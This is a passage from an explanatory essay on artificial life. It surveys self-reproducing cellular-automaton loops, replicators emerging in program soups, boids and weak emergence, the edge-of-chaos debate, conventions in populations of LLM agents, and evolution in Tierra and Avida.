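3. The offspring is a square, so repeating the same program builds all four sides. A program for the whole square would not have fitted in the ring.
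4. After three left turns the tip runs into the arm's own base and fuses with it. The signals that have come down the arm now circulate in the new ring.
5. Signals collide at the join and produce two new ones. A "5" travels back to the parent, withdrawing the connection behind it, and starts a new arm at the parent's next corner. A "6 0" enters the offspring and starts an arm there.

At step 151 the offspring is identical to the parent at step 0. The loop passes Langton's test because the arm's tip executes the signals and the junction copies them. Langton called the copying "transcription", which in biology means making RNA from DNA. The copying is more like DNA replication, and he used the word "replication" in his 1989 chapter.

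When another loop is in its way, a loop retracts its arm and blocks its own ring, and its program then disappears signal by signal. The first loop has four offspring, and each of those has only two. The colony grows outward with live loops at its edge and empty loops at its center, and Langton compared it to a coral reef.

Langton's loop can build nothing except copies of itself. Its rules cover only the situations that arise in normal operation, so a stray cell or a damaged signal usually wrecks it. Every loop carries the same program, so there is no variation for selection to act on. By 1993 other researchers had made a loop of five cells that reproduced in 15 steps, which suggests that much of what reproduction requires was in the rule table rather than in the loop.

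Sayama (1998), in *Self-reproduction of the SR loop*, animated Langton's cycle and treated a loop's death as a failure of function. He then added a ninth state that dissolves a failed loop and clears the space for others. In the next version, the evoloop of 1999, loops that collide can leave offspring with an altered program and a different size, and these offspring reproduce in their altered form. The collisions supply variation under a fixed rule, so Sayama needed no random mutations. Small loops finish sooner and need less room, so the population evolves mostly towards the smallest loop that still works, and this evolution does not last long.

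### Replicators that nobody wrote

People designed each of these machines and wrote the ancestor program from which Tierra's organisms descend. Other work starts from random material. Around 1990 Walter Fontana let small functions act on one another at random, and the population often collapsed into copies of the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. When two identity functions meet, they produce a third, so this is copying of the trivial kind. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) credits John Koza with noticing that random search can find Lisp programs that really copy themselves.

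In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each and gave it no fitness function. Their language has ten instructions, two of which copy a byte from one place to another, and most byte values do nothing. In each epoch, the computer joins programs in random pairs, runs each pair as a single 128-byte program for a limited time and splits it again. Code and data share the same bytes, so a running pair can overwrite itself. If one half copies itself over the other, the soup then contains two copies of that program. The programs don't need anything like von Neumann's constructor to reproduce, because the computer executes any bytes it is given, so a copy of a program's bytes is already a working program.

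Self-copying programs took over the soup in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. To find out why, the researchers varied the conditions. Takeovers were about as common without random mutations. In runs of only 128 epochs, where most takeovers would come from replicators present from the start, takeovers occurred in 3 of 1,000. When the researchers added a single hand-written replicator to the soup, it took over within 128 epochs in 22 per cent of runs. They concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

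Whether replicators emerge also depends on the programming language. In one version of Forth a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. SUBLEQ has one instruction, and the shortest self-copier the team could write in it took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version. Neither version of SUBLEQ produced a replicator in billions of executions, although replicators the team inserted spread quickly.

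Later work by the same Google group undercuts the conclusion about how replicators arise. The 2024 experiments had detected takeovers, by measuring how far the soup could be compressed, and had no reliable way to detect the first replicator. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test for single programs, which checks whether a program's copies still copy themselves after five rounds among random bytes. They then counted how many programs each method had to go through, on average, before it found a replicator:

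| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random programs, bytes as frequent as those the soup writes | 1.7 million |
| Random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |

Interaction finds replicators more effectively than blind sampling, but using more instructions works better still. The comparison somewhat favours using more instructions, since a person who knew the language chose the byte frequencies for that method. Even so, interaction is not an especially good way to find a replicator. It is necessary for a takeover, though, because a program can't spread unless it interacts with others.

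### Programs that copy and compute

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave programs polynomials to compute as well as the opportunity to copy themselves. They started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes for the Z80, an old 8-bit processor that has no multiplication instruction. The programs were divided among 32 niches, each with its own polynomial. In every epoch, each program was tested on three inputs. A program that failed had a 30 per cent chance of being run with a partner, while one that passed had a 100 per cent chance, minus a deduction for running time. Programs that passed were not copied automatically and still had to overwrite their partners using their own instructions. The partner was usually a neighbour, but 5 per cent of the time it came from anywhere in the population.

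Over a million epochs, programs emerged that could both copy themselves and compute. The first successful replicators were long chains of instructions that filled all 32 bytes, and the number of solved polynomials fell as they spread. They were later displaced by replicators built on LDIR, an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which needed only a few bytes for copying and so had room for arithmetic. The tests sped up this change but did not cause it, since LDIR replicators also survive mutations better. When the researchers removed LDIR and two related instructions, a loop that copies one byte at a time took over instead. Without the tests, the loop had still not fully taken over after ten million epochs.

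The 5 per cent of distant pairings were essential, since niches with no contact solved only linear polynomials. Populations that worked entirely on a single polynomial did little better. In separate runs for each of the 32 polynomials, they solved at most 15 of the easiest. In the connected niches, programs that had solved an easy polynomial could spread to a niche with a harder one and evolve further there.

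In a minority of runs, programs also evolved to behave differently during the test, which was the only time that running time counted against them. During the test, one of the processor's registers held the input, which was rarely zero. The same register always started at zero when programs were paired. These programs checked the register and stopped early if it was not zero.

The processor's designers had built in the copy instruction, LDIR, so programs only had to evolve a way to use it. Evolving self-replication also did not help programs solve the polynomials. In a control experiment, the system copied the programs, which left all 32 bytes free for arithmetic, and these programs solved more of the hard polynomials than the self-replicating ones did.

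### Copying, heritable variation and indefinite evolution

These cases show that copying, heritable variation and the capacity to evolve indefinitely are separate properties. Langton's odd-number rule has the first two. If one cell of a pattern changes, the rule copies the changed pattern just as faithfully. But it copies all patterns at the same rate, so there is no selection among variants. Langton's loop copies itself far more actively, but it has no heritable variation. Evoloops vary and compete, but they compete almost only on size.

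Langton dropped universal construction as unnecessary, but it looks more useful for producing machines whose descendants could become more complicated, which was von Neumann's aim. He knew that simpler things can copy themselves, and a comment in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls universal construction "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only has to do that. A universal constructor can build whatever its tape describes, including something more complicated than itself, so its logic does not limit how complicated its descendants can become. This only makes greater complexity possible. Von Neumann did not supply any selection that would produce it, and he thought the question of whether machines could evolve towards greater efficiency was still too vague to answer, because nobody had defined efficiency for them.

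The Z80 programs have selection, and there are 2^256 possible programs of 32 bytes, far more than any population could try. Longer programs could compute harder functions, but the researchers limited the tasks to 32 polynomials chosen in advance. A population that had solved all 32 could still gain by running faster or copying more reliably, but not by computing anything new.

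## Emergence: complex behaviour from local rules

Langton's loop copies itself, although each entry in its rule table concerns only one cell and its neighbours. Researchers in artificial life call such large-scale behaviour emergent, and their favourite example is a flock of birds. Craig Reynolds, a programmer at the computer maker Symbolics, wanted to animate a flock without plotting every bird's path by hand. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules, with the most urgent first:

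1. Steer away from neighbours that are about to get too close.
2. Match the speed and heading of the neighbours.
3. Steer towards the centre of the neighbours.

Each rule produces a requested acceleration, and the program has to combine the three. Reynolds first averaged them, which worked in open air but failed near obstacles. Requests to turn left and right can cancel out, so that the boid flies into a wall. Over a grid of city streets, north and east may both be good directions while their average leads into a building. He therefore limited each boid's total acceleration and had the program allocate it to the rules in order of priority. Suppose the limit is 1, the first rule requests 0.7 and the second requests 0.5. The second then gets only 0.3, and the third gets nothing until the danger of collision has passed.

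Boids released near one another soon fly in the same direction at about the same speed and turn together, although none of the rules describes a flock. If they start too close together, they burst outwards. Small flocks merge, and a large flock can split to pass an obstacle on both sides. It can split because the third rule is local, so a boid follows the neighbours on its own side whatever the others do. In an earlier version, Reynolds steered every boid towards the centre of the whole flock, and scattered boids all converged on one point at once. He concluded that flocking depends on each animal having a limited view.

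Reynolds's program shows that a flock needs no leader, but it is much weaker evidence about how real birds flock. He admitted that its success was hard to measure objectively, and he relied partly on viewers recognising the motion as flocking. He also thought it was a better model of fish in murky water than of birds, which can see a long way.

He also had trouble directing the boids, because he could not predict a run from the rules and starting positions. He found this charming, except when he had a deadline. Nothing was random after the start, so the same starting conditions always produced the same flight.

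### Weak emergence

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines weak emergence for a system S made of many parts, whose states change according to a rule D. A large-scale state P of S is weakly emergent if it follows from D and the external conditions but can be derived from them only by simulation, which means applying D over and over, one step at a time. The external conditions are the starting state, whatever enters or leaves the system, and the outcome of every chance event, so in a closed system without chance they are just the starting state.

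The definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Bedau added that a being with unlimited powers of calculation would work through the steps faster than we do but could not skip them.

In the version Bedau criticised, strong emergence is the much bolder idea that a whole has causal powers over its parts that do not come from the parts' own activity. A strongly emergent flock would affect its birds in ways that no rule for individual birds could explain. Boids can't form such a flock, because their program contains only rules for individuals. Bedau found strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and of no use to science. He noted that its defenders kept citing the same papers on embryos and consciousness, which were about 25 years old.

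Emergence is different from surprise, although the philosopher David Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, uses "weak emergence" for high-level facts that are unexpected given the low-level principles. Whether a fact is unexpected depends on the observer. Reynolds presumably stopped being surprised by his simulated flocks, but he still had to run the program to see where they went.

A fact can also be surprising without being weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. Edward Fredkin's odd-number rule that makes five copies of any pattern is an example. Under this rule the effects of separate cells add up, with pairs cancelling. One step can be written as the sum 1 + x + x⁻¹ + y + y⁻¹, where 1 stands for the cell itself and the other terms for shifts by one cell in the four directions. Two steps correspond to the square of this sum, in which the cross terms cancel in pairs, leaving 1 + x² + x⁻² +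 y² + y⁻². Squaring again gives shifts of four cells, then eight, and so on. One can therefore predict, without computing the steps between, that a pattern less than 1,024 cells across will have become five separate copies after 1,024 steps.

Jason Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, used "emergent" in another sense, for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. This definition compares models and leaves open whether anyone could have derived the ability without training the larger one. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the sudden jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer counts only if ten tokens in a row are correct, and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Its score is p¹⁰.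 As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent to 60 per cent. Where this explanation holds, a forecaster who tracks p can predict the jump.

### The glider fails the test

Bedau illustrated his definition with Conway's Game of Life. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that returns to its original shape after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. The same rule applies everywhere on the grid, so the next four steps must move it one cell further again. We can therefore work out, without simulating a million steps, that after that many steps on an otherwise empty, infinite grid the glider will be 250,000 cells further along the diagonal. This means the flight of a lone glider is not weakly emergent, although people often cite the glider as a model case of emergence.

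The appearance of gliders in a random field is a better candidate. Bedau asked whether a glider would appear within 100 steps and last for at least 12. In one random field a glider was forming by step 26, while another field had produced none by step 115, and he knew of no way to tell the two apart beforehand. The R pentomino, another pattern of five live cells, is even harder to predict. It grows irregularly and throws off gliders, then settles down after 1,103 steps into a pattern that, apart from the escaped gliders, fits in an area of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out that it would not grow for ever was to run it.

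Bedau's definition has a practical weakness. He had no proof that there is no shortcut for the R pentomino, and relied on the fact that nobody had found one. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports a related objection, made by Wilson in 2013, that weak emergence can only be about what we are able to know. Bedau can reply that whether a shortcut exists is a mathematical fact. But then calling something weakly emergent is a mathematical conjecture, which a theorem could disprove. This has already happened for part of flocking. In 2007 Felipe Cucker and Steve Smale proved that in a simpler model, in which birds only match velocities, the whole flock reaches a common velocity under certain conditions.

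The definition is also broad. Bedau accepted that countless arbitrary and uninteresting states of the Game of Life are weakly emergent, and he called weak emergence the rule in complex systems. Calling a behaviour emergent in his sense therefore describes how one has to find out about it, and doesn't imply that it is lifelike, useful or dangerous.

### The edge of chaos

Most rules for cellular automata produce nothing as interesting as the Game of Life, and Langton looked for a number that would help identify the ones that do. He chose one state as quiescent (resting) and defined λ (lambda) as the share of entries in the rule table that lead to any other state. With K states and a neighbourhood of N cells, the table has K^N entries. If n of them lead to the quiescent state, then λ = (K^N − n) / K^N.

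The Game of Life has two states and a neighbourhood of nine cells, so its rule table has 2⁹ = 512 entries. Dead is the quiescent state. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, which can happen in 56 ways. A live cell survives with two live neighbours, in 28 ways, or with three, in 56. In total, 140 entries lead to a live cell, so λ = 140/512, or about 0.273.

Langton sampled many random rules at each value of λ and looked at their average behaviour. At low values, the grid soon froze. As λ rose, the grid first settled into short cycles, then produced long-lived, irregular structures, and finally appeared random. He compared the change to the transition between a solid and a fluid. According to Yaeger, who heard him speak on it in 1990, Langton placed the critical point at about 0.24 and called it the edge of chaos.

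He also claimed that rules capable of complex computation are most likely to lie near this transition. Any computation has to store information and move it around. Information can't travel in a frozen grid and soon gets scrambled in a chaotic one, so a computer seems to need something in between. In his 1990 talk, Langton extended the idea to life, conjecturing that living systems could evolve only at the edge of chaos and that evolution is a process of learning to avoid both the frozen and the chaotic states.

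The Game of Life is only weak evidence for Langton's claim. It can carry out any computation and its λ is close to his critical value, but Conway picked the rule for its interesting behaviour, and about 10¹²⁹ other rules for the same neighbourhood have exactly the same λ. λ is also a poor guide to what a particular rule does. If every cell keeps its present state, nothing ever happens, yet λ is 1/2, the value at which Langton expected the most disorder. Such exceptions don't refute his claim, because it was about averages.

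### Packard's experiment repeated

Norman Packard tested the idea by letting a genetic algorithm choose the rules. His automata were rows of cells in state 0 or 1. Each cell's next state depended on its own state and those of three neighbours on either side, so a rule table had 128 entries. The task was to decide which state was in the majority at the start. If more than half of the cells were 1, the whole row should end as 1s, and otherwise as 0s. This is hard because each cell responds to only seven cells, while the majority depends on the whole row. After 100 generations the rules clustered around λ values of 0.24 and 0.83, near the two transitions for automata of this kind. Packard took this as evidence that evolution favours the edge of chaos when the task requires computation.

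Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, ran a similar experiment. They used populations of 100 rules, with starting λ values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and rows of 149 cells joined into a ring. In each generation they tested every rule on 300 new starting patterns, half with a majority of 1s and half with a majority of 0s. A rule's score was the average share of cells that ended in the correct state. They varied the number of steps before scoring because, in early tests, some rules had flipped the whole row between 0s and 1s and happened to be right when scored. The best 50 rules passed unchanged into the next generation, and the algorithm made 50 new ones by recombination and mutation.

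After 30 runs of 100 generations, the rules clustered around 0.43 and 0.57, with none near 0.24 or 0.83. Mitchell and her colleagues expected values near 1/2 on theoretical grounds, because the task treats 0s and 1s alike. A rule with a low λ maps most neighbourhoods to 0. When most cells in a row are 1s, such a rule will sometimes reduce their number and may then give the wrong answer. The best solution they knew, a rule that Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin had designed by hand, has a λ of exactly 1/2. It scored about 0.98, while no evolved rule scored above 0.95.

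They also ran the algorithm with selection switched off. The population still drifted towards 1/2, because most possible tables contain about as many 1s as 0s. Selection explained the two peaks. The successful rules in each run turned most patterns into one state unless the pattern contained a large block of the other state, which they expanded. Such rules work best when the fraction of 1s in their table is a little above or below 1/2.

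Mitchell and colleagues could not obtain all of Packard's settings and never found out why his results differed. They tested one known difference, a mechanism in his algorithm that kept the population diverse, but it had little effect on their result. Their experiment removes Packard's evidence but can't refute Langton's general claim. The majority task was a poor test of that claim because its symmetry favours values near 1/2, whatever is true of other computations.

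Some of the idea survives. Very low and very high values of λ predict dull behaviour fairly well, and Langton and William Wootters found a sharp transition, at about 0.27, in one class of automata as the number of states goes to infinity. Better evidence comes from a different kind of system, the logistic map, a one-line formula that turns each number in a series into the next. In *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber describe work on this map by Crutchfield and Karl Young. At the setting where the series first becomes chaotic, the kind of machine needed to describe it abruptly becomes more powerful. The result concerns the structure of the series and does not show that evolution would lead to such a setting.

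Bedau reports an evolutionary result that resembles Langton's conjecture more closely. In a model of Packard's, agents searched a simulated world for food, and their genes determined how they responded to their surroundings. When the mutation rate was too low, the population stuck to one strategy, and when it was too high, strategies became random. The population used its food best just below the transition between these two regimes, which lay between about one mutation in 1,000 and one in 100. The researchers then let each agent inherit its own mutation rate. Under selection the rates evolved into this range, whereas in control runs without selection they wandered. When the researchers scrambled all the behavioural genes, the mutation rates rose while the population found new strategies, then fell again. This result concerns the balance between keeping good genes and trying new ones, so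 it doesn't support λ as a measure of computing ability.

### What undecidability means for testing

Langton used the halting problem to argue for running systems to see what they do. The problem also applies to the Game of Life, because patterns on its infinite grid can imitate any computer. No algorithm can therefore determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down.

On a finite grid, a program can always answer the same question. The ring of 149 cells has 2¹⁴⁹ possible configurations, or about 7 × 10⁴⁴, so it must eventually repeat one. Because the rule is deterministic, everything after that repeats too. A program can run the ring until a configuration repeats, then report whether the pattern has frozen or is cycling. In the worst case, this would take about 10²⁸ years at a billion steps per second, so the obstacle for finite systems is computing time rather than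 undecidability.

Questions with a time limit are easier to answer. Anyone can find out whether a given pattern will produce a glider within 100 steps by running it for 100 steps. A language model with fixed settings can be tested on a given prompt in the same way, since it computes each token in a limited number of operations. But there are too many possible prompts to test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten tokens, so testers have to sample. If 1,000 random trials turn up no failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, but only for inputs drawn in the same way, not for those an adversary finds by searching for failures.

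Even when a general question is undecidable, engineers can still prove things about a particular program, or choose a design simple enough to make proof possible. For example, we can tell without running a simulation that an empty grid in the Game of Life stays empty.

### Conventions among language models

Nobody can write down a language model's behaviour as three rules, as Reynolds did for his boids, so researchers who put models together in groups don't know exactly what each one will do in any situation. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied groups of 24 to 200 LLM agents, each a copy of a large language model with its own memory. In every round the experimenters paired two agents at random and had each pick a name from a shared list. If the names matched, both agents gained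 points. If not, both lost points and saw what the other had picked. An agent's prompt contained only its own recent games and did not mention that it belonged to a group.

Groups nevertheless converged on a single name without central coordination. This happened with all four models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. The researchers also added agents that always used a different name. A large enough minority of these agents could switch the whole group to that name, and the size required varied greatly between models.

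Groups could favour one name over another even when single agents that the researchers tested before any games showed no initial preference. Suppose that agents begin undecided but are slightly quicker to give up name B than name A after a failed match. A new agent's first choice would not reveal this difference, but its effect accumulates over many games and most groups end up with A.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models' training data included this kind of game and that the models were reproducing its known outcome. This seriously challenges the claim that the agents developed conventions by themselves. It explains the group bias less convincingly, because the fact that such games end in agreement doesn't determine which name the group will agree on.

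The bias may also be predictable from tests of a single agent, even though it is emergent. With two names and a memory of five games, an agent can have only 4⁵ = 1,024 possible full histories, since each game has four outcomes. A tester could measure how one agent responds to each of them, and to the shorter histories at the start, and then use the results to simulate a group of any size without running the language model again. Agents that converse freely and remember thousands of words have too many possible histories for this method, so testers would have to run the group itself.

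## Evolution without a set goal: Tierra and Avida

The genetic algorithms that Packard and Mitchell ran on cellular automata evolved rules to maximise a score. Thomas Ray, a tropical ecologist at the University of Delaware, thought that this kind of evolution could never produce life. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he called simulations with predefined genes and fitness functions "dead ended, not alive".

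Predefined genes limit what can evolve. A genome that lists limb lengths and joint timings can only describe robots with those limbs, however long the program runs. Ray objected to the fitness function because, in a genetic algorithm, the simulator does the copying, based on the experimenter's score. This is set selection. If programs copy themselves, fitness is whatever helps a program get copied in its surroundings, which include other programs. Ray built Tierra (Spanish for "Earth") to produce this implicit selection.

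### Why ordinary programs do not survive mutation

Researchers at Los Alamos, including Langton, warned Ray not to expect much. According to Levy's 1992 book, they thought mutations would halt the system. They had good reason, because almost none of the possible programs in ordinary machine code work, so a random change to a working one nearly always breaks it.

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology*, Ray (1993) blamed much of this on the numbers written inside instructions. A typical machine instruction has 16 to 32 bits, which allows between 65,536 and about 4 billion patterns, but the processor has at most a few hundred operations. Most patterns differ only in a number, such as an amount to add or an address to jump to. The genetic code has 64 codons, the three-letter groups in DNA that specify amino acids. Ray suspected that a random swap among 64 alternatives is more likely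 to give something useful than one among billions, but he admitted he had no data on this.

He therefore gave Tierra only 32 five-bit instructions, with no numbers inside them. Every five-bit pattern is a valid instruction. If the processor can't carry one out, it records an error and moves on. A program that needs a number has to build it by flipping the lowest bit of a stored value and shifting all the bits to the left. Starting from zero, the sequence flip, shift, flip, shift, shift gives 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 in turn.

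Without numbers, a jump instruction can't specify an address. Ray took his solution from proteins, which find one another by complementary shapes, without coordinates. A short pattern of do-nothing instructions, which he called a template, follows each jump. These instructions come in two kinds, 0 and 1. If the template is 0001, the processor searches outward in both directions for the nearest 1110 and continues from there. The jump still works if the target has moved, whereas a fixed address would point to the wrong place.

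This language evolved at the first attempt. Ray concluded that he had learned nothing about evolvability, because he had tested only one language and it had worked. He later compared it with three others, which evolved to different degrees and in different ways, but he still couldn't tell which features were responsible. His account of brittleness was a plausible guess that had led to a working design.

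### How Tierra works

Tierra is a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which Ray chose partly for safety. Its memory, which he called the soup, holds about 60,000 instructions. He started each run with one program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which copies itself as follows:

1. It searches for the templates that mark its beginning (1111) and its end (1110), and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
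2. It requests a free block of memory of that length.
3. It calls its copying procedure, marked by the template 1100, which copies the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
4. It executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy its own processor, and goes back to step 2.

The first copy takes 839 steps and each later one takes 813. Of the 80 instructions, 48 are do-nothing instructions that serve as templates.

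Only the program that owns a block of memory can write to it, but any program can read or execute what is there. Ray compared this to a semi-permeable cell membrane. The system gives each program's processor a slice of time in turn, and the experimenter decides how the slice depends on the program's length. If all programs get equal slices, short programs have an advantage because they have less to copy. If slices are proportional to length, selection is neutral towards size.

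When the soup is 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom. A program usually moves up one place when it makes an error, and it can move down by successfully executing either of two difficult instructions. Faulty programs therefore tend to die early, but every program's risk of death rises with age.

Tierra also introduces errors by design. It flips one random bit in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions executed, and one bit in the copies for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At that copying error rate, roughly one in every 12 to 31 copies of the ancestor contains an error. Instructions also occasionally execute incorrectly, so the one that adds 1 may add 0 or 2. Tierra has no built-in measure of how good a program is.

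### Parasites, and programs that use parasites

Ray first ran Tierra on the night of 3 January 1990, expecting to need years of further work before anything evolved. Programs of 79 instructions soon overtook the ancestor. Then a program of 45 instructions began to spread, although it was too short to copy itself.

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray traced how a single changed bit can produce such a program. Instruction 42 of the ancestor, counting from 0, is a 0 in the template 1100, which marks the copying procedure. If it becomes a 1, the template reads 1110, which marks the end of the program. The mutant therefore measures its length as 45, and its offspring receives only instructions 0 to 44. This offspring, named 45aaa, has no copying procedure. When it calls one, its processor searches for 1100 outside the program's own block, usually up to a limit of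 200 to 400 instructions. If an ancestor lies within range, the processor runs the ancestor's copying code. The processor still holds the address and length of 45aaa, so it copies 45aaa.

The ancestor's copying loop takes ten steps per instruction, so a program with 35 fewer instructions saves about 350 steps per copy. The host stays intact but now has a faster competitor for processor time and memory. If hosts become rare, most parasites have no copying code within range. Their failed calls count as errors, the reaper deletes them, and the hosts recover. The two populations rise and fall as predators and prey do in the standard equations of ecology.

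In some runs, programs of 79 instructions dominated for long periods, and parasites repeatedly appeared but failed to spread. Ray tested one of these hosts by placing 45aaa, a parasite of 45 instructions, between two copies of it. The parasite reproduced a little and then died out. According to Levy, resistant hosts left no record of size and location in the processor, so a parasite that used their code lost the record of its own size and location. The drawback was that the hosts had to measure themselves again before each copy. A parasite of 51 instructions eventually overcame the resistance. It had seven new instructions in place of one of the 45 in 45aaa, and 14 other parasites of the same length failed in the same test.

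Ray also found hyper-parasites, which use parasites to copy themselves. One of them has 80 instructions and differs from the ancestor in 19. When a parasite calls the hyper-parasite's copying procedure, the procedure jumps into the hyper-parasite's main loop instead of returning control to the parasite. That loop measures the hyper-parasite and stores its address and length in the parasite's processor, which from then on copies the hyper-parasite. In the run Ray described, this drove the parasites to extinction.

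The surviving programs were closely related, and some of their descendants shrank to 61 instructions by sharing code. One of their jumps goes to a template at the end of a program, so it works only if a similar program lies just before them in memory. Programs of 27 instructions then spread by sitting between two of these neighbours and capturing the jump. Ray called the first kind social and the second kind cheaters, which are convenient names for behaviour that consists only of where a jump lands.

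Ray also switched mutation off to study the ecology alone. He put 20 sizes of host together, and after 30 million instructions only eight remained. When he repeated this with the parasite 45aaa added, 16 sizes remained, including 45aaa. He thought that parasites hold back the most successful host and leave room for the others, as some predators do in nature. He reported only this one comparison, so the numbers are weak evidence.

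Genetic algorithms had already shown that variation and selection can produce adaptation, so the biologist Graham Bell, quoted by Levy, overstated the case when he called Tierra "the first logical demonstration of the validity of the Darwinian theory of evolution". Tierra's novelty was the source of its selection pressure. Resistance to parasites became useful only because parasites had evolved, not because Ray rewarded it.

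### Where the runs levelled off

When all programs got equal time slices, they became much shorter. The smallest had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 steps, 5.75 times faster than the ancestor. Other runs, which differed only in their random numbers, got no shorter than 27 or 30 instructions, however long Ray left them. Progress was fastest when mutation affected about one program in four per generation. At twice that rate, populations often died out.

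The 22-instruction program, whose code Ray (1995) published with comments, has an odd design that a programmer would avoid on most real computers. It executes "divide" near the beginning, before it has made a copy. The first attempt always fails, but Tierra tolerates errors, so the program continues, makes its copy and returns to the same instruction, which then succeeds.

In *Complex Structures*, Ray (1995) described eight further runs in a different instruction set, with an ancestor of 82 instructions. The smallest programs in these runs ranged from 23 to 43 instructions, and running the system longer brought no significant further evolution. Ray noticed that the longer programs were generally more efficient for each instruction copied. The ancestor's copying loop copies an instruction, reduces a counter, checks whether the counter has reached zero and jumps back. Only the first two steps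 do useful work. The 43-instruction program performs these two steps three times before each check, which programmers call unrolling the loop. It uses 3.33 steps per instruction copied, compared with 8.39 for the ancestor.

Ray suggested that such programs might not be inferior solutions. But when programs get equal time slices, how fast each one reproduces depends on the total number of steps it needs to make a whole copy. The 43-instruction program needs 143 steps, while a 24-instruction program from another run needs only 95. The longer program is cleverer but takes about 50% longer to copy itself, so its run does look stuck.

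Results differed in runs where selection was neutral towards size. Programs of about 80 instructions dominated for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, and then programs of 400 to 800 instructions replaced them within one or two million more. Two of these populations later died. Ray had not lowered the mutation rate, and he thought the programs had become too long to copy accurately.

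He also collected more than 29,000 self-replicating genotypes, of over 300 sizes, in several days of running. A count of genotypes can't establish that evolution was open-ended, because many of the differences between them may have had no effect on their behavior.

### Avida and its rewards

Tierra's programs did nothing useful, and Ray wanted to try rewarding programs for useful work. Avida, a later system of the same type, does this. Like Tierra's, its programs copy themselves and use templates for jumps, but their language has 26 instructions. They occupy cells on a grid, and each new program goes into its parent's cell or one of the eight neighboring cells, replacing whatever was there.

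The experimenter can reward programs for computing logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The reward is extra processor time, so a successful program copies itself faster. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used nine functions. Avida has only one built-in logic operation, NAND, which gives 0 if both input bits are 1 and otherwise gives 1. Programs have to build everything else from it:

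| Function | Result is 1 when | Fewest NANDs | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | A is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | they differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | they are equal | 5 | 32 |

EQU ("equals") is the hardest. The four-bit inputs 1100 and 1010 agree in the first and last positions, so the answer is 1001. To get it with five NANDs, a program can first invert both inputs, giving 0011 and 0101. The NAND of these is 1110, the NAND of the original inputs is 0111, and the NAND of those two results is 1001. The calculation includes NOT and NAND, so a program that already computes them has some of what it needs for EQU.

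These rewards bring back part of a set goal. A program earns each reward only once, but the multipliers combine, so one that computes all nine functions gets 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as much processor time for its length as one that computes none. Multipliers this large can make the experimenter's preferences outweigh nearly everything else. Programs must still copy themselves, however high they score, so one that computes EQU but has lost that ability leaves no offspring.

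### The origin of a complex function

Lenski and his colleagues wanted to know how evolution produces a feature that needs many parts. Critics of evolutionary theory have long cited the eye as too complicated to evolve. Fossils rarely preserve all the intermediate stages, but in Avida the researchers could record every ancestor.

Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but could not compute any of the functions. The program had 50 instructions, of which 15 were for reproduction and 35 did nothing. Each population then evolved for about 16,000 generations, measured by the ancestor's generation time.

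EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions earned rewards, but in none of 50 when only EQU was rewarded. Programs in the second group were shorter and reproduced faster, and its populations tried an average of 21.5 million different genotypes, compared with 12.2 million in the first group, so fewer chances do not explain why they never evolved EQU.

The researchers then removed the rewards for one or two of the eight simpler functions, testing every possible combination in ten populations. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, or 34 per cent, and at least once for every combination. The drop from 46 per cent could be due to chance. Evolving EQU required some of the simpler functions as stepping stones, but no particular one or pair.

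The route to EQU could be indirect. In one population, the first program with EQU came 111 mutational steps after the ancestor. Of those steps, 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The step just before EQU was among the most harmful, because it destroyed NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two programs in the population had this genotype. The next mutation produced EQU in one of their offspring but destroyed AND. Losing NAND and AND divided the program's reward by 2 and 4, and gaining EQU multiplied it by 32, for a net fourfold increase.

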